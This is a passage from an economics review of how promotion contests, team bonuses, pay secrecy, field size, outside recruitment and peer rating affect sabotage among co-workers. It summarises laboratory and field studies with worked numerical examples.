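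Drago and Garvey estimated the size of the promotion incentive from how many people in each work group earned more than their job and background would predict, and by how much. In groups with longer-serving members, they estimated that an employee had a 51.5% chance of saying colleagues never refused to share equipment. When the expected prize rose from about $30 to $63 a week, the estimated chance fell to 41.6%, or to 47.3% when they allowed the effect of promotion incentives to depend on how varied people's tasks were and how often they met their supervisors. Larger prizes did less harm in groups that met often with their supervisors, perhaps because the supervisors could see who was helping.

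Lending tools is only one kind of help, and employers may choose pay schemes to suit how much their workers need to cooperate. The study's working paper found more helping where piece rates were common and less where profit-sharing was common, but the published version found little effect of either. The evidence that promotion incentives discourage helping is therefore stronger than the evidence about other kinds of pay. Serious free riding would still explain the weak effect of profit-sharing, since one worker's help barely changes what that worker receives from a large company's profits.

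A team bonus in a small group gives each member more reason to help. *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives* (Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring, 2019) tested such a bonus on 108 students in Cologne, who worked in groups of three. Each participant chose how much effort to put into their own output and how much to help or sabotage both teammates. The person with the highest output won an individual bonus of up to €12. Some groups also received a team bonus that paid every member 5 or 10 cents for each unit the group produced.

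One unit of help raised each teammate's output by one unit, so it earned the helper two units' worth of team bonus. But it also made the helper less likely to win the individual bonus. A participant who cared only about money would help until

2k − Δ/60 = marginal cost of help,

where k is the team bonus per unit and Δ is the individual bonus. If the left-hand side is negative, the participant gains from sabotage instead. With a team bonus of 5 cents, the two incentives cancel when the individual bonus is €6.

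| Individual bonus | Average help without a team bonus | With 5 cents per unit | With 10 cents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| €3 | −3.8 | 3.7 | 10.1 |
| €6 | −5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| €9 | −6.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| €12 | −9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Negative numbers in the table represent sabotage. Without a team bonus, 63% of participants sabotaged their teammates at least once and never helped them. That share fell to 22% with the smaller team bonus and 8% with the larger one.

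The smaller team bonus reduced sabotage more than the model predicted when the individual bonus was large. With an individual bonus of €12, the model predicted that participants would choose 6 units of sabotage, but on average they chose almost none. Perhaps even a small shared reward encourages people to think of each other as teammates.

Participants with a team bonus also worked harder on their own output. When the individual bonus was €12, average effort was 18.6 without a team bonus, 21.8 with the smaller one and 28.9 with the larger one. Groups with a team bonus produced more per euro of pay, though doubling the team bonus brought no clear further gain.

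These results suggest that an organisation that needs to rank its members can reduce sabotage by adding a modest team bonus. But the experiment does not show how well this works in larger teams. Each participant received the full 5 or 10 cents for every unit, on top of other pay, whereas members who divide a fixed share of output receive less per unit as the team grows. Participants also made their decisions by choosing numbers, and did so only once, so they could not build trust or retaliate.

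### Sabotage inside teams

Team pay deters sabotage only if the members want the team to succeed. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, consider regions competing to host an airport. Some residents would gain jobs, while others would suffer from noise and traffic and may sabotage their own region's bid. Opponents of the airport can also free ride, because they all benefit when one person undermines the bid. In the model, only the resident with the most to lose in each region sabotages the bid.

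Members who want the team to succeed may still compete over how to divide the rewards. In 2006, Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón modeled a team whose members share their joint output according to their contributions. Sabotage reduces the total but increases the saboteur's share of it. They found that people spend less time on sabotage when shares depend less on individual contributions. In the model, someone who is unwilling to sabotage a particular colleague is also unwilling to sabotage anyone less able than that colleague.

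Sharing proceeds by contribution rewards sabotage only when the rise in the saboteur's share more than offsets the fall in the total. Suppose two people each produce 10 units worth 6 each and divide the proceeds in proportion to output. Each receives 60. If one destroys 2 units of the other's output, the saboteur's share rises from 10/20 to 10/18, but the total falls from 120 to 108. The saboteur still receives 60, because this scheme is equivalent to a piece rate of 6 per unit. If the firm instead divided a fixed bonus of 120 in the same way, the saboteur would receive about 66.7.

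Team members may also harm a colleague to influence what the owner decides to pay. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) models a project with two members, A and B, who are paid only if it succeeds. Before the owner sets their pay, each can make the other's work easier or harder, which takes no effort. If A makes B's work harder, the owner finds it cheaper to rely on A, and so offers A more and B less.

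In one of their numerical examples, the project is worth 4 if it succeeds, and the owner promises the two members a total of 1 for success. A's part of this payment is

1 / (1 + √(A's cost level ÷ B's cost level)).

Costs range from 8, when a colleague helps as much as possible, to 10, when a colleague does as much harm as possible.

| What the members do | A's expected profit | B's expected profit | Owner's expected profit |
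|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 0.347 | 0.347 | 2.381 |
| A sabotages and B helps | 0.351 | 0.319 | 2.297 |
| Both sabotage | 0.322 | 0.322 | 2.210 |

Each member earns slightly more by sabotaging, whatever the other does. So both sabotage, and everyone ends up worse off than if the two had helped each other.

The owner can prevent this by promising to pay both members the same amount. A would then earn only 0.333 by sabotaging B, because the sabotage would make success less likely without increasing A's share. Both members help instead, and the owner's profit is nearly 8% higher than when both sabotage. If sabotage could double the members' cost levels, from 8 to 16, the gain would be about 26%.

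The owner only has to promise in advance that both members will be paid the same, and can set the amount later. This promise is easier to keep when market conditions change, and equal-pay laws may make it more credible. An owner who could commit to exact payments from the start would do even better, because the more productive member could then earn more without any reason to sabotage the other.

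Equal pay can leave an unusually productive team member worse off, even if a colleague helps them more. Equal pay is also unnecessary if the members' contributions complement each other strongly enough, because harming a colleague then makes one's own work much less valuable. Bose and colleagues also assume that sabotage requires no effort and carries no risk. Otherwise, a small pay difference might not provoke it.

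Sharing today's rewards equally does not remove competition over future ones. If a firm will eventually promote one member of a team, the members are still rivals for the post. Drago and Garvey found that promotion incentives reduced helping more in groups with longer-serving members, who may have had better prospects of promotion.

People may also hold back help because good results could make their later pay riskier. Bose and colleagues describe a 2002 model by Auriol, Friebel and Pechlivanos in which nobody initially knows how able the members of a team are. If they perform well, the owner concludes that they are able and ties their future pay more closely to results. Members who dislike risk would rather avoid this, so they help each other less. The owner can encourage more help by promising to keep future incentives relatively weak, even if the team does well.

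## What should contestants know about one another?

A firm with one post to fill has to rank the candidates however it pays its staff, and some people sabotage colleagues to rank higher even when rank doesn't affect their pay. An organiser who keeps the ranking can limit what contestants know about one another, so that they cannot tell whom to sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest this may be the most important remedy, since much of the harm from sabotage depends on people seeing each other's talent or past results.

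An organiser can hide or show who the rivals are, how able they are, who is ahead, and who has committed sabotage. People who don't know which colleagues they are competing against can only do damage at random. If they know their rivals but not their abilities or scores, they have to guess which one is likely to beat them. Hiding who committed sabotage helps the saboteur and doesn't protect the target.

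### Hiding who is ahead

Suppose a contestant has two rivals, one in the lead and one far behind. Each unit of damage to the leader raises the contestant's chance of winning by 0.05, and each unit to the other rival raises it by 0.01. With a prize gap of 120 and the sabotage costs of the worked example, a contestant who knows the standings does 3 units of damage, all to the leader. A contestant who cannot tell the rivals apart expects each unit to add 0.03, and therefore does 1.8 units of damage, of which 0.9 on average falls on the leader. Hiding the standings thus reduces total sabotage by 40% and damage to the leader by 70%. It would have no effect if damaging either rival raised the contestant's chance of winning by the same amount.

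Secrecy also makes early work safer. Two rivals who know who is leading would destroy 6 units of the leader's output, compared with 1.8 if neither knew.

*Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) tested the effect of hiding interim standings in the three-person laboratory contests where players sabotaged leaders and held back early on. Early effort rose when the organiser withheld the standings.

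Evidence from professional competition is less favourable to the theory. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined teams that knew the first-stage result before playing the second stage. In theory, the leading team should sabotage its opponent to protect the lead, and the trailing team should take more risks. The data supported neither prediction. But each team had only one possible target, so this result is weak evidence about whether secrecy protects leaders in larger contests.

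Even false signs of ability can attract attacks. Male satin bowerbirds build decorated structures, called bowers, to attract females, and often wreck those of other males. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2001 study in which bowers suffered more destruction when researchers had added unusually large numbers of berries to them.

### Sabotage for status

Hiding the standings may matter even when nobody can win a prize. *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013) reports an experiment with 585 students in Rennes and Lyon. In each of ten rounds, the students joined a new group of three, received a fixed €1, and had two minutes to decode numbers into letters. The task was chosen to be boring, and they could stop at any time and read a magazine.

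Some participants saw only their own score, while others also saw the scores and ranks of their group. In one version with ranks, participants could buy extra units to inflate their own score. In another, they could pay 5 cents per unit to reduce the others' scores, without the victims learning who had done it.

| Version | Average score from own work | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| No ranks | 23.15 | 23.15 |
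| Ranks | 28.84 | 28.84 |
| Ranks, with the option to inflate one's own score | 28.14 | 28.99 |
| Ranks, with the option to sabotage | 25.51 | 25.09 |

Showing people their ranks raised output by about a quarter, but letting them sabotage one another removed about two thirds of that gain. Most of the loss came from people working less, since saboteurs destroyed only 0.42 units per person. People did no work in about 8% of cases when sabotage was possible, compared with less than 1% when they only saw their ranks. Participants who never sabotaged anyone also tended to work less, even in rounds when nobody sabotaged them.

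In any one round, about 7% of participants paid to sabotage someone, but 35% did so at least once during the session. When the computer also awarded a gold medal to the best performer and a donkey hat to the worst, these figures rose to 14% and 51%.

Targets also differed from those in a contest with a single prize. Participants attacked the person ranked immediately above them, or someone with the same score. A person in third place could gain a rank by overtaking the person in second, without reaching the leader. An organiser worried about status would therefore need to hide the whole ranking, not just the leader's name.

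Making the scores slightly imprecise did not reduce sabotage. In a further version with medals and donkey hats, participants saw rivals' scores that could be off by up to two units. In any one round, 17.5% of them committed sabotage, compared with 13.75% when scores were exact, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Charness and colleagues suggest that uncertainty discouraged some people but led others to do extra damage to be sure of gaining a rank. Participants also still had a good idea of where they stood, because an error of two units is small compared with typical scores of about 25.

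The experiment had no version in which people could sabotage each other without seeing ranks, so we can't tell from it how much hiding ranks would reduce sabotage. Some sabotage would probably remain. *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2022) combined 93 studies in which people could reduce others' earnings with no prospect of financial gain. On average, people did so about 30% of the time.

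### Showing who committed sabotage

Hiding saboteurs' identities does not prevent revenge. In the status experiment, people who were sabotaged in one round committed more sabotage in the next, even though they were in a different group and did not know who had harmed them.

*Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004) compared hidden and known saboteurs. It placed 180 students in groups of three that stayed together for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, players could pay a small amount to make effort more expensive for either rival. Everyone then saw how expensive each player's effort had become and chose how much to exert. A player's chance of winning equalled their share of the group's total effort. The winner received 1,500 points and each loser 500.

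Players knew each other only by colour, and in half the groups they also learned which colour had sabotaged them. Some groups had three equally able players, while others mixed strong and weak players, with effort costing the weak 40% more. Everyone knew who was strong.

| Group | Share of opportunities for sabotage taken, saboteurs hidden | Share taken, saboteurs known |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal players | 48% | 54% |
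| Two strong and one weak | 55% | 40% |
| One strong and two weak | 63% | 53% |

Revealing who the saboteurs were reduced sabotage only in the groups of unequal ability, and the evidence is weaker for groups with one strong player. In those groups, however, the strong player benefited most and was sabotaged in 56% of cases instead of 74%. Sabotage appeared to increase among players of equal ability, but this may be due to chance.

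Knowing who was responsible also made revenge more precise. In groups with one strong and two weak players, weak players sabotaged by one rival attacked both rivals in the next round 58% of the time when they could not identify the culprit, and 33% of the time when they could. Anonymity can therefore lead victims to retaliate against people who did not sabotage them.

The results also suggest that hiding ability could lead weak players to sabotage more in some contests. When saboteurs' identities were hidden, weak players attacked a strong rival 74% of the time when there was one, but 50% when there were two. Harbring and colleagues think that weak players facing two strong rivals tended to give up. If they had not known how strong their rivals were, they might have kept trying to win, through sabotage as well as work.

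Other experiments suggest that anonymity encourages destruction. Charness and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Abbink and Sadrieh in which people could destroy each other's money for no gain, and did so more often when they could pass the damage off as random losses.

Secrecy about sabotage can also make people suspicious. Dato and Nieken found that, without information about an opponent's sabotage, men expected to suffer more of it than women did and sabotaged more themselves. When contestants received an imprecise signal of the sabotage they faced, men and women had similar expectations and the difference in their behaviour disappeared. An organiser might therefore be able to correct exaggerated fears by reporting how common sabotage is, without naming anyone. But a smaller difference between men and women does not necessarily mean less sabotage overall.

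### When retaliation escalates

The threat of revenge can deter a first attack, but taking revenge can start a feud. In *Vendettas*, Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014) studied pairs of players who each began with some chance of winning a prize. The players took turns, and on each turn a player could pay to take some of the other's chance. The game ended when both players left each other alone for two turns in a row or neither could take any more.

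Two thirds of cases ended in the worst possible outcome, even though players who cared only about their own winnings would not have retaliated. Feuds occurred even when an attack brought no immediate gain, and negative emotions played an important part. Karakostas and colleagues found that players chose to do harm in 60% of decisions in such games, twice the average across all the games they examined.

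Harbring and colleagues also gave players many opportunities to retaliate, but sabotage did not escalate nearly as much. This may be because their players could also improve their chances through productive effort, whereas the players in *Vendettas* could only attack or hold back. An organiser who reveals saboteurs should therefore watch for feuds, and may do better to punish saboteurs officially than to leave punishment to the victims.

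### Hiding targets while exposing saboteurs

These findings favour a contest in which people do not know whom to attack but expect their victims to find out who attacked them. Gürtler and colleagues varied what players knew about the standings, while Harbring and colleagues varied what players knew about saboteurs but always told them who was strong. Testing the combination would require comparing four versions of the same contest, with standings and saboteurs each either hidden or shown, which neither experiment did.

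Publicising sabotage could also reveal standings that the organiser wants to hide. If saboteurs usually attack the leader, announcing that two people have sabotaged Ana suggests that she is ahead. The organiser could tell only Ana, or wait until the contest is over. Waiting would keep the standings hidden, but it would deter only those who expect to meet their victims again.

Contestants can still retaliate against one another when their real names are hidden. In the experiment by Harbring and colleagues, it was enough that each player kept the same colour throughout. Such labels would, however, make it harder for people to take revenge outside the contest.

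Saboteurs are much harder to expose at work than in a laboratory, where the computer records every act. An employee whose results suddenly fall may not know whether to blame a colleague or bad luck.

### The limits of secrecy

People who share an office can often see who is good at the job, whatever the organiser keeps confidential. In repeated contests, the names of past winners are also public, so everyone knows who is likely to do well next time. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in judo world championships, where competitors' rankings are known, higher-ranked competitors face more of the illegal defensive moves that researchers count as sabotage. They suggest regularly adding newcomers whose ability nobody knows.

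The organiser may also be tempted to break a promise of secrecy. Gürtler and Harbring modelled an organiser who cannot commit to a policy in advance and found that the organiser reveals interim results when they are fairly close. Contestants who understand this can infer from silence that someone is well ahead. The model is about motivating effort, but sabotage also tends to be worst in close contests. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that making stronger horses carry extra weight in British racing made races more even but also increased interference between horses.

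Secrecy can also reduce effort, since people often work harder when they know how they compare with others. In the status experiment, even when sabotage was possible, participants who saw their ranks finished with slightly higher average scores than those who saw no ranks and could not sabotage anyone. However, Charness and colleagues cite a field experiment by Barankay in which salespeople worked less after learning their rank, apparently because it discouraged them.

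An organiser can avoid some of this drawback by telling people privately how they are doing. Workers can learn from their mistakes and compare themselves with a fixed standard without seeing anyone else's score. They can also learn their own rank without learning who is above them. *A Case for Pay Secrecy* (Blumkin, Lagziel and Margalioth, 2022) describes a German warehouse with 65 workers whose managers began doing this in 2001. Productivity rose, and workers were no more likely to leave.

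Private ranks suited the warehouse because people worked separately and had few chances to observe each other. They also earned a piece rate on top of a fixed salary, so they were not competing for a prize. In a group of three, keeping ranks private would conceal much less, because someone in last place would know that both colleagues were ahead.

### Does pay secrecy help?

Hiding the standings does little if everyone can see who received the largest bonus. Pay secrecy could hide bonuses while still letting the firm pay people different amounts. It is therefore a possible alternative to equal pay, which can prevent sabotage in teams but may leave the most productive members worse off.

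Blumkin and colleagues model a firm that employs equally able workers in pairs. Each worker receives a rate w for every unit of effort and compares it with v, the rate they believe their partner receives. The burden of effort e is

(e²/2) × [1 − γ(w − v)],

where γ measures how much workers care about relative pay. Effort feels less burdensome to workers who think they earn more than their partner, and more burdensome to those who think they earn less. Each worker therefore chooses

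e = w / [1 − γ(w − v)].

A pair's output is the square root of the product of the partners' efforts, so a pair produces nothing if either partner does no work.

If workers can see each other's pay, the cheapest policy is to pay everyone equally, because any difference that encourages one partner discourages the other, and the firm needs both to work. If pay is secret, workers know only the average rate across the firm. The firm can lower that average by paying a minority very little, which makes everyone else believe they probably earn more than their partner.

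Suppose the firm needs an average output of 10 per pair and γ is 0.5. Paying 80% of workers and giving the rest nothing for effort produces the following results:

| | Open, equal pay | Secret, unequal pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per unit of effort | 10 | 6.1 for 80% of workers, 0 for the rest |
| Effort | 10 | 15.6 for 80% of workers, 0 for the rest |
| Average output per pair | 10 | 10 |
| Average pay per pair | 200 | 152 |

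In the model, a zero rate represents the lowest pay a worker would accept for minimal effort. In 64% of pairs, both partners work hard because each believes they are probably the better paid. The firm saves 24%, but if γ were 0.2, the same secret policy would cost 20% more than equal pay. Blumkin and colleagues show that some secret, unequal policy is cheaper than any open one whenever γ times the required output is above 3. They also find that workers may gain from secrecy if they care enough about relative pay.

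The model does not include sabotage, and the firm saves most when workers care strongly about being ahead, the same desire that appears to have led people to sabotage each other for status. Secrecy also leaves the motive to harm a teammate to influence what the owner pays, because the saboteur gains from higher pay whether or not anyone else knows about it. Equal pay removes that gain. In a contest, prizes motivate people only if they know how large the prizes are, so the organiser can hide only who received them.

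Hiding contestants' ability can also make unequal pay less acceptable. Blumkin and colleagues describe a month-long experiment by Breza and colleagues with 378 manufacturing workers in India. When workers could not easily see how productive their colleagues were, unequal pay reduced attendance by 18 percentage points, and even the better-paid came to work less often. Unequal pay had no clear effect when workers could see that better-paid colleagues produced more. But information about who produces more would also help a saboteur identify the strongest rival.

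Secrecy can also be hard to maintain. Managers in the Indian experiment kept pay confidential, yet by the end about 87% of workers could accurately report what colleagues in their unit earned. At a large commercial bank, by contrast, Cullen and Perez-Truglia found that employees who learned about salaries did not tell even their closest colleagues. Firms may not be free to require secrecy. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board and federal courts have found that bans on discussing pay violate employees' rights, although enforcement has been weak.

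## Do outside candidates or a larger field reduce sabotage?

Where secrecy fails, an organiser can still add rivals to make sabotaging the strongest contestant less worthwhile. More people can compete for the same prize, or a firm can consider outside candidates for a vacancy.

### Why a larger field can help

Sabotaging one rival also helps the saboteur's other rivals. In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) studied lobbyists who can promote their own cause or undermine particular competitors. He concluded that this shared benefit makes sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it is mainly a problem when there are few competitors.

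Suppose n level contestants compete for one prize, and only the differences between their outputs matter. If Ana produces one more unit, her chance of winning rises by some amount, g. If Ben destroys one unit of her output, her chance falls by g. Someone has to win, so the other n − 1 contestants gain g between them. Since they are level, each of them, including Ben, gains

g / (n − 1).

In a contest with n contestants, a unit of one's own output is therefore worth n − 1 times as much as a unit taken from one rival. The two are worth the same with two contestants, but with eleven, one's own output is worth ten times as much.

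The effect of a larger field on sabotage depends on whether attacking one rival makes it harder to attack another. It does when, for example, a saboteur has limited time and each attack leaves less of it for the next. With the worked example's cost functions, each contestant's total sabotage is then effort divided by 2(n − 1). If attacking one rival makes it no harder to attack another, contestants do less damage to each rival as the field grows, but they have more rivals to damage, and their total sabotage stays at half of effort.

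The following figures assume a prize gap of 120 and normally distributed luck.

| Contestants | Effort | Sabotage by each, if cost depends on the total | Sabotage by each, if each rival has a separate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

If the cost of sabotage depends on the total amount, a larger field also lets the organiser offer a larger prize. With three contestants instead of two, the best prize gap rises from 40 to 80, and the net surplus per contestant rises from 3 to 9. If sabotaging each rival has a separate cost, a larger field reduces sabotage only as much as it reduces effort.

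A larger field can reduce sabotage under either kind of cost if people are reluctant to do even a little damage. Suppose this reluctance again adds 2 to the cost of every unit of sabotage. With four contestants and a gap of 120, the first unit of damage to a rival gains the saboteur only about 1.8, so nobody sabotages. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe simulations by Amegashie in which sabotage likewise disappears in large contests.

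A larger field reduces sabotage only if the additional contestants have a real chance of winning. If Ben expects Ana to beat everyone else, harming her helps him as much in a field of ten as in a field of two, because the other eight have no real chance of beating him.

### The cost in effort

As the table shows, a larger field can discourage work, which is why research on contests without sabotage often recommends a small one. In *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) modelled an organiser who admits only the most able applicants, each of whom knows their own ability but not the others'. In their model, the highest effort by any one person comes from a winner-takes-all contest between two people.

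Contestants also gain most from sabotage in a two-person contest, because no third contestant shares the benefit and the prize gap is as wide as the budget allows. Allowing for sabotage can reverse the advice. In the worked example, when the cost depends on total sabotage and the organiser sets the best prize gap for each field, each contestant puts in 2 units of effort in a field of two and 4 in a field of three.

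An organiser who cares about everyone's work should admit more people even without sabotage. Liu and colleagues would maximise total effort by giving equal prizes to everyone admitted except the person who comes last, assuming each extra unit of effort is equally burdensome. The best number to admit depends on how ability varies, but in a very large pool it is never more than about 32% of applicants. If sabotage were possible, these prizes would probably lead contestants to sabotage the weakest among them, as in Yumoto's model.

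In 755 software contests with random assignment, most of the 2,775 participants performed worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled performed better (*Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*). A larger field may therefore be better suited to getting one excellent result than to getting good work from everybody.

### Evidence on the number of contestants

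Few studies have tested whether sabotage falls as the field grows. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), in *How many winners are good to have?*, found that the number of contestants had virtually no effect on behaviour in the laboratory, as the model they were testing predicted. This is consistent with Konrad, because each act of sabotage in their experiment reduced the output of every rival. A saboteur therefore gained on everyone, just as a productive contestant does, and no rival benefited from sabotage aimed at someone else. With the costs of the worked example, sabotage of this kind would be half of effort in a field of any size.

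A later experiment did find less sabotage per person in larger groups. *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) analysed the choices of 195 participants who competed for a prize of 200 points, worth €18. They chose how many points to spend on effort and on sabotage for each possible number of active contestants, up to five. The paper's model predicted that sabotage would fall from 49 points with two contestants to about 8 with five, while effort would fall only from 50 to 32.

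Each contestant sabotaged less as the group grew, but the fall was less steep than predicted. Sabotage was below the prediction with two contestants and above it with three, four or five. Each contestant still suffered more sabotage in larger groups because more people were doing it. Stäbler concluded that enlarging the field is a poor remedy and that an organiser who can choose the number of contestants may do better with fewer.

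This conclusion may not apply where saboteurs have to choose their victims. In Stäbler's experiment, too, one payment damaged every rival, so each additional participant was both another attacker and another victim. The predicted fall in sabotage relative to effort also had a different cause than in the derivation above. Each further unit of damage did less harm to rivals whom others had already attacked. More spiteful participants sabotaged more, and spite may matter more in a larger group if one payment hurts more people.

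Stäbler also tested the effect of hiding from contestants how many rivals they face. This had little effect on average effort or sabotage, but it raised the group's output by around 30% in the settings where a contestant had at least a 6% chance of being alone. People who were alone without knowing it worked as if they had rivals, and nobody damaged their output.

The only large field study comes from Threadless, a website where designers compete to have their T-shirt designs printed. The average contest had 407 entries, and people could anonymously rate each one from zero to five stars. *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019) examined 38 million ratings from 511 contests, comparing the ratings people gave in contests they had entered with those they gave in contests they had not.

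A larger field should offer little protection from sabotage, because giving one rival zero stars doesn't make it harder to give zero stars to the next. In the model of Riedl and colleagues, skilled contestants sabotage each other. If an eleventh skilled contestant joins a contest that has ten, all ten sabotage the newcomer and the newcomer sabotages all ten, which adds 20 acts of sabotage.

Riedl and colleagues report more sabotage in larger contests, but the average effect is small. In the smallest contests, people were about 1.2 percentage points less likely to give a design zero stars when they had entered the contest than when they had not. In the largest contests, they were about 0.4 points less likely. On average, entrants were less lenient in larger contests, but still no harsher than non-entrants.

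The best designers behaved differently from the average. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) found that skilled members marked down their closest competitors but were lenient towards people who did not threaten them. A field of hundreds may therefore contain a much smaller contest among those who could win. The paper's 2019 draft estimates that excluding potentially strategic ratings would change the winner in 12% of contests, although much of this could come from people giving their own designs five stars.

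### Adding an outsider

*External Recruitment as an Incentive Device* (Chen, 2005) argues that considering outsiders for a vacancy makes sabotage less rewarding compared with productive work. If two insiders and one outsider compete for a promotion, and the insiders can sabotage only each other, then sabotage helps an insider against one rival, while productive work helps against both.

Let a be the increase in an insider's chance of promotion from one more unit of lead over the colleague, and b the increase from one more unit of lead over the outsider. Effort widens both leads and brings a + b, while sabotage widens only the first and brings a. With the costs of the worked example,

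sabotage ÷ effort = ½ × a / (a + b).

If all three candidates are roughly level, a equals b, and sabotage falls from a half to a quarter of effort. This holds whether the cost depends on total sabotage or on the sabotage of each rival separately, because each insider has only one person to attack. Adding one outsider can therefore reduce sabotage even when adding more insiders would not.

The outsider must have a real chance of winning. If the firm interviews outsiders but always promotes from within, b is zero and sabotage stays at half of effort. But if the outsider is almost certain to win, the insiders have little reason to work or sabotage. The following figures again assume a prize gap of 120 and normally distributed luck.

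| Competition for the post | Each insider's chance | Effort | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two insiders only | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| A level outsider | 33% | 6 | 1.5 |
| An outsider 11.3 units ahead | 7% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| A level outsider who must win by 5.6 units | 44% | 6.4 | 2.4 |

Insiders must also be unable to harm the outsider's chances. They usually have no access to the outsider's current work, but they could still spread rumours about the candidate or be hostile when interviewing them. Such attacks would restore some of the motive for sabotage that the outsider was meant to remove.

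A large organisation may find suitable outside candidates in other parts of the organisation. Amegashie cites Lazear's account of the telephone company AT&T, which before its break-up usually chose its president from a subsidiary instead of the head office. People at the head office appeared to sabotage each other more than people in different subsidiaries did.

The firm does not always have to hire the outsider. Chowdhury and Gürtler model outside candidates as a fixed level of performance that insiders cannot influence, and the firm looks elsewhere if its own people perform poorly. Insiders then face something like an absolute standard while also competing with each other. Chen also finds that outside recruitment can prevent shirking and collusion. Without it, two insiders could agree to make little effort, knowing that one of them would get the post anyway.

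### What outside candidates cost

Outsiders make promotion less likely for existing staff. In the example, adding an evenly matched outsider does not reduce effort, but each insider's expected gain from the contest, after the costs of effort and sabotage, falls from 33 to about 20. The firm may have to raise basic pay to keep its staff. More outsiders, or a much stronger one, would also reduce effort.

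Chan (1996), in *External Recruitment versus Internal Promotion*, considers how a firm might restore the incentive to work. A larger prize would help, but it could also encourage disruptive office politics. The firm can instead handicap outsiders by appointing an outsider only if that person is clearly better than the insiders.

However, a handicap restores some of the motive for sabotage. In the last row of the table, the outsider has to beat both insiders by at least 5.6 units. Compared with an equal contest, effort rises from 6 to 6.4 and sabotage from 1.5 to 2.4. The insiders are again competing mainly with each other. A handicap makes more sense when the outsider is so strong that the insiders would otherwise give up.

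Outsiders sometimes make insiders work harder. Kräkel, Szech and von Bieberstein, in *Externalities in Recruiting*, study this in a model without sabotage. Suppose two insiders compete for a prize of 100, and effort costs one of them a quarter of what it costs the other. The abler insider puts in 64 units of effort and the weaker one 16. If an outsider as able as the stronger insider joins, the weaker insider gives up, but the stronger one now has a serious rival and puts in 100, so the firm gets 100 units from its own staff instead of 80.

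Evenly matched insiders already have strong incentives, so an outsider adds less. Kräkel and colleagues therefore expect little outside recruitment at firms that screen their junior staff carefully, such as large law firms. But sabotage tends to be worst between close rivals, so these firms may benefit most from an outsider as protection against it.

### Evidence on outside hiring

If firms handicap outsiders, those they do hire should be unusually able and go on to win more promotions. Chan (2006), in *External Recruitment and Intrafirm Mobility*, found this pattern in the personnel records of a financial corporation in the United States. But the records come from one company, and a firm could favour insiders for reasons unrelated to incentives. For example, insiders know the organisation and have skills specific to it, according to a review published by IZA World of Labor. The review also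 finds that the preference for insiders is stronger in higher-level jobs.

No field study seems to have measured whether employees sabotage each other less when outsiders can apply. A test would have to compare similar vacancies, some open to outsiders and some not, and record how the internal candidates treated each other before the decision. One measure could be how often colleagues refused to share equipment, which Drago and Garvey asked Australian employees.

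## Who should do the judging?

Outsiders can also serve as judges. They are most useful where contestants would otherwise rate one another, as colleagues do in many staff reviews and scientists do in peer review. A contestant who rates a rival can harm that rival's record with a low score, without tampering with their work.

Sabotage is especially easy when competitors rate each other. Writing down a 2 takes no longer than writing down an 8, and a harsh rater can always claim to have given an honest opinion. In the worked example, people stop sabotaging because each further unit takes more effort than the last. Lowering a rating further takes no extra effort, so a selfish rater without scruples would give every serious rival the lowest possible mark, even for a small prize.

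### Stuffing envelopes

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) tested how people use this opportunity in *Tournaments and Office Politics*. According to their 2007 working paper, 160 students worked in groups of eight for 30 minutes. They repeatedly completed and printed a form letter, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside, taking 60 to 90 seconds each time. Each student then counted the envelopes in each of the others' boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same as supervisor. For a neutral standard, Carpenter and colleagues also hired a postal worker to count the envelopes and judge whether they could be delivered.

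Participants earned $1 per envelope, multiplied by its quality rating. In half of the groups, the person with the highest quality-adjusted total also won $25. The rating used for pay was either the supervisor's alone or the average of the ratings by the supervisor and the seven other participants. In the groups paid only the piece rate, it made no clear difference whose ratings counted, so the table combines those groups.

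| Average per person | Piece rate | Bonus, supervisor decides | Bonus, rivals help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by the other participants | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

When the supervisor decided who got the bonus, it raised output by about one envelope, a barely statistically significant increase. When rivals helped decide, people completed fewer envelopes than with no bonus. Their rivals also credited them with about a fifth less good work than the postal worker did.

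Most raters understated a rival's output slightly instead of lying outright. Nearly 80% of counts were correct under the piece rate, but fewer than half were correct when the counts affected the bonus. Raters typically reported a rival's lead of four envelopes as a lead of three. They reported that a rival had produced nothing in only nine of about 280 cases. They marked rivals down more freely on quality, where opinions can honestly differ. The estimates imply that they took about 0.19 off the quality score of a rival who had completed as many envelopes as they had.

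Nobody could damage an envelope, so output fell because people worked less. Only 60% of those whose rivals helped decide the bonus expected the others to report output correctly, while almost everyone else in the experiment expected correct reports. Once Carpenter and colleagues took these expectations into account, the fall in output disappeared. People seem to have worked less because they expected unfair ratings. However, they were asked what they had expected at the end of the session, so some may have claimed to expect unfair ratings as an excuse for a poor result.

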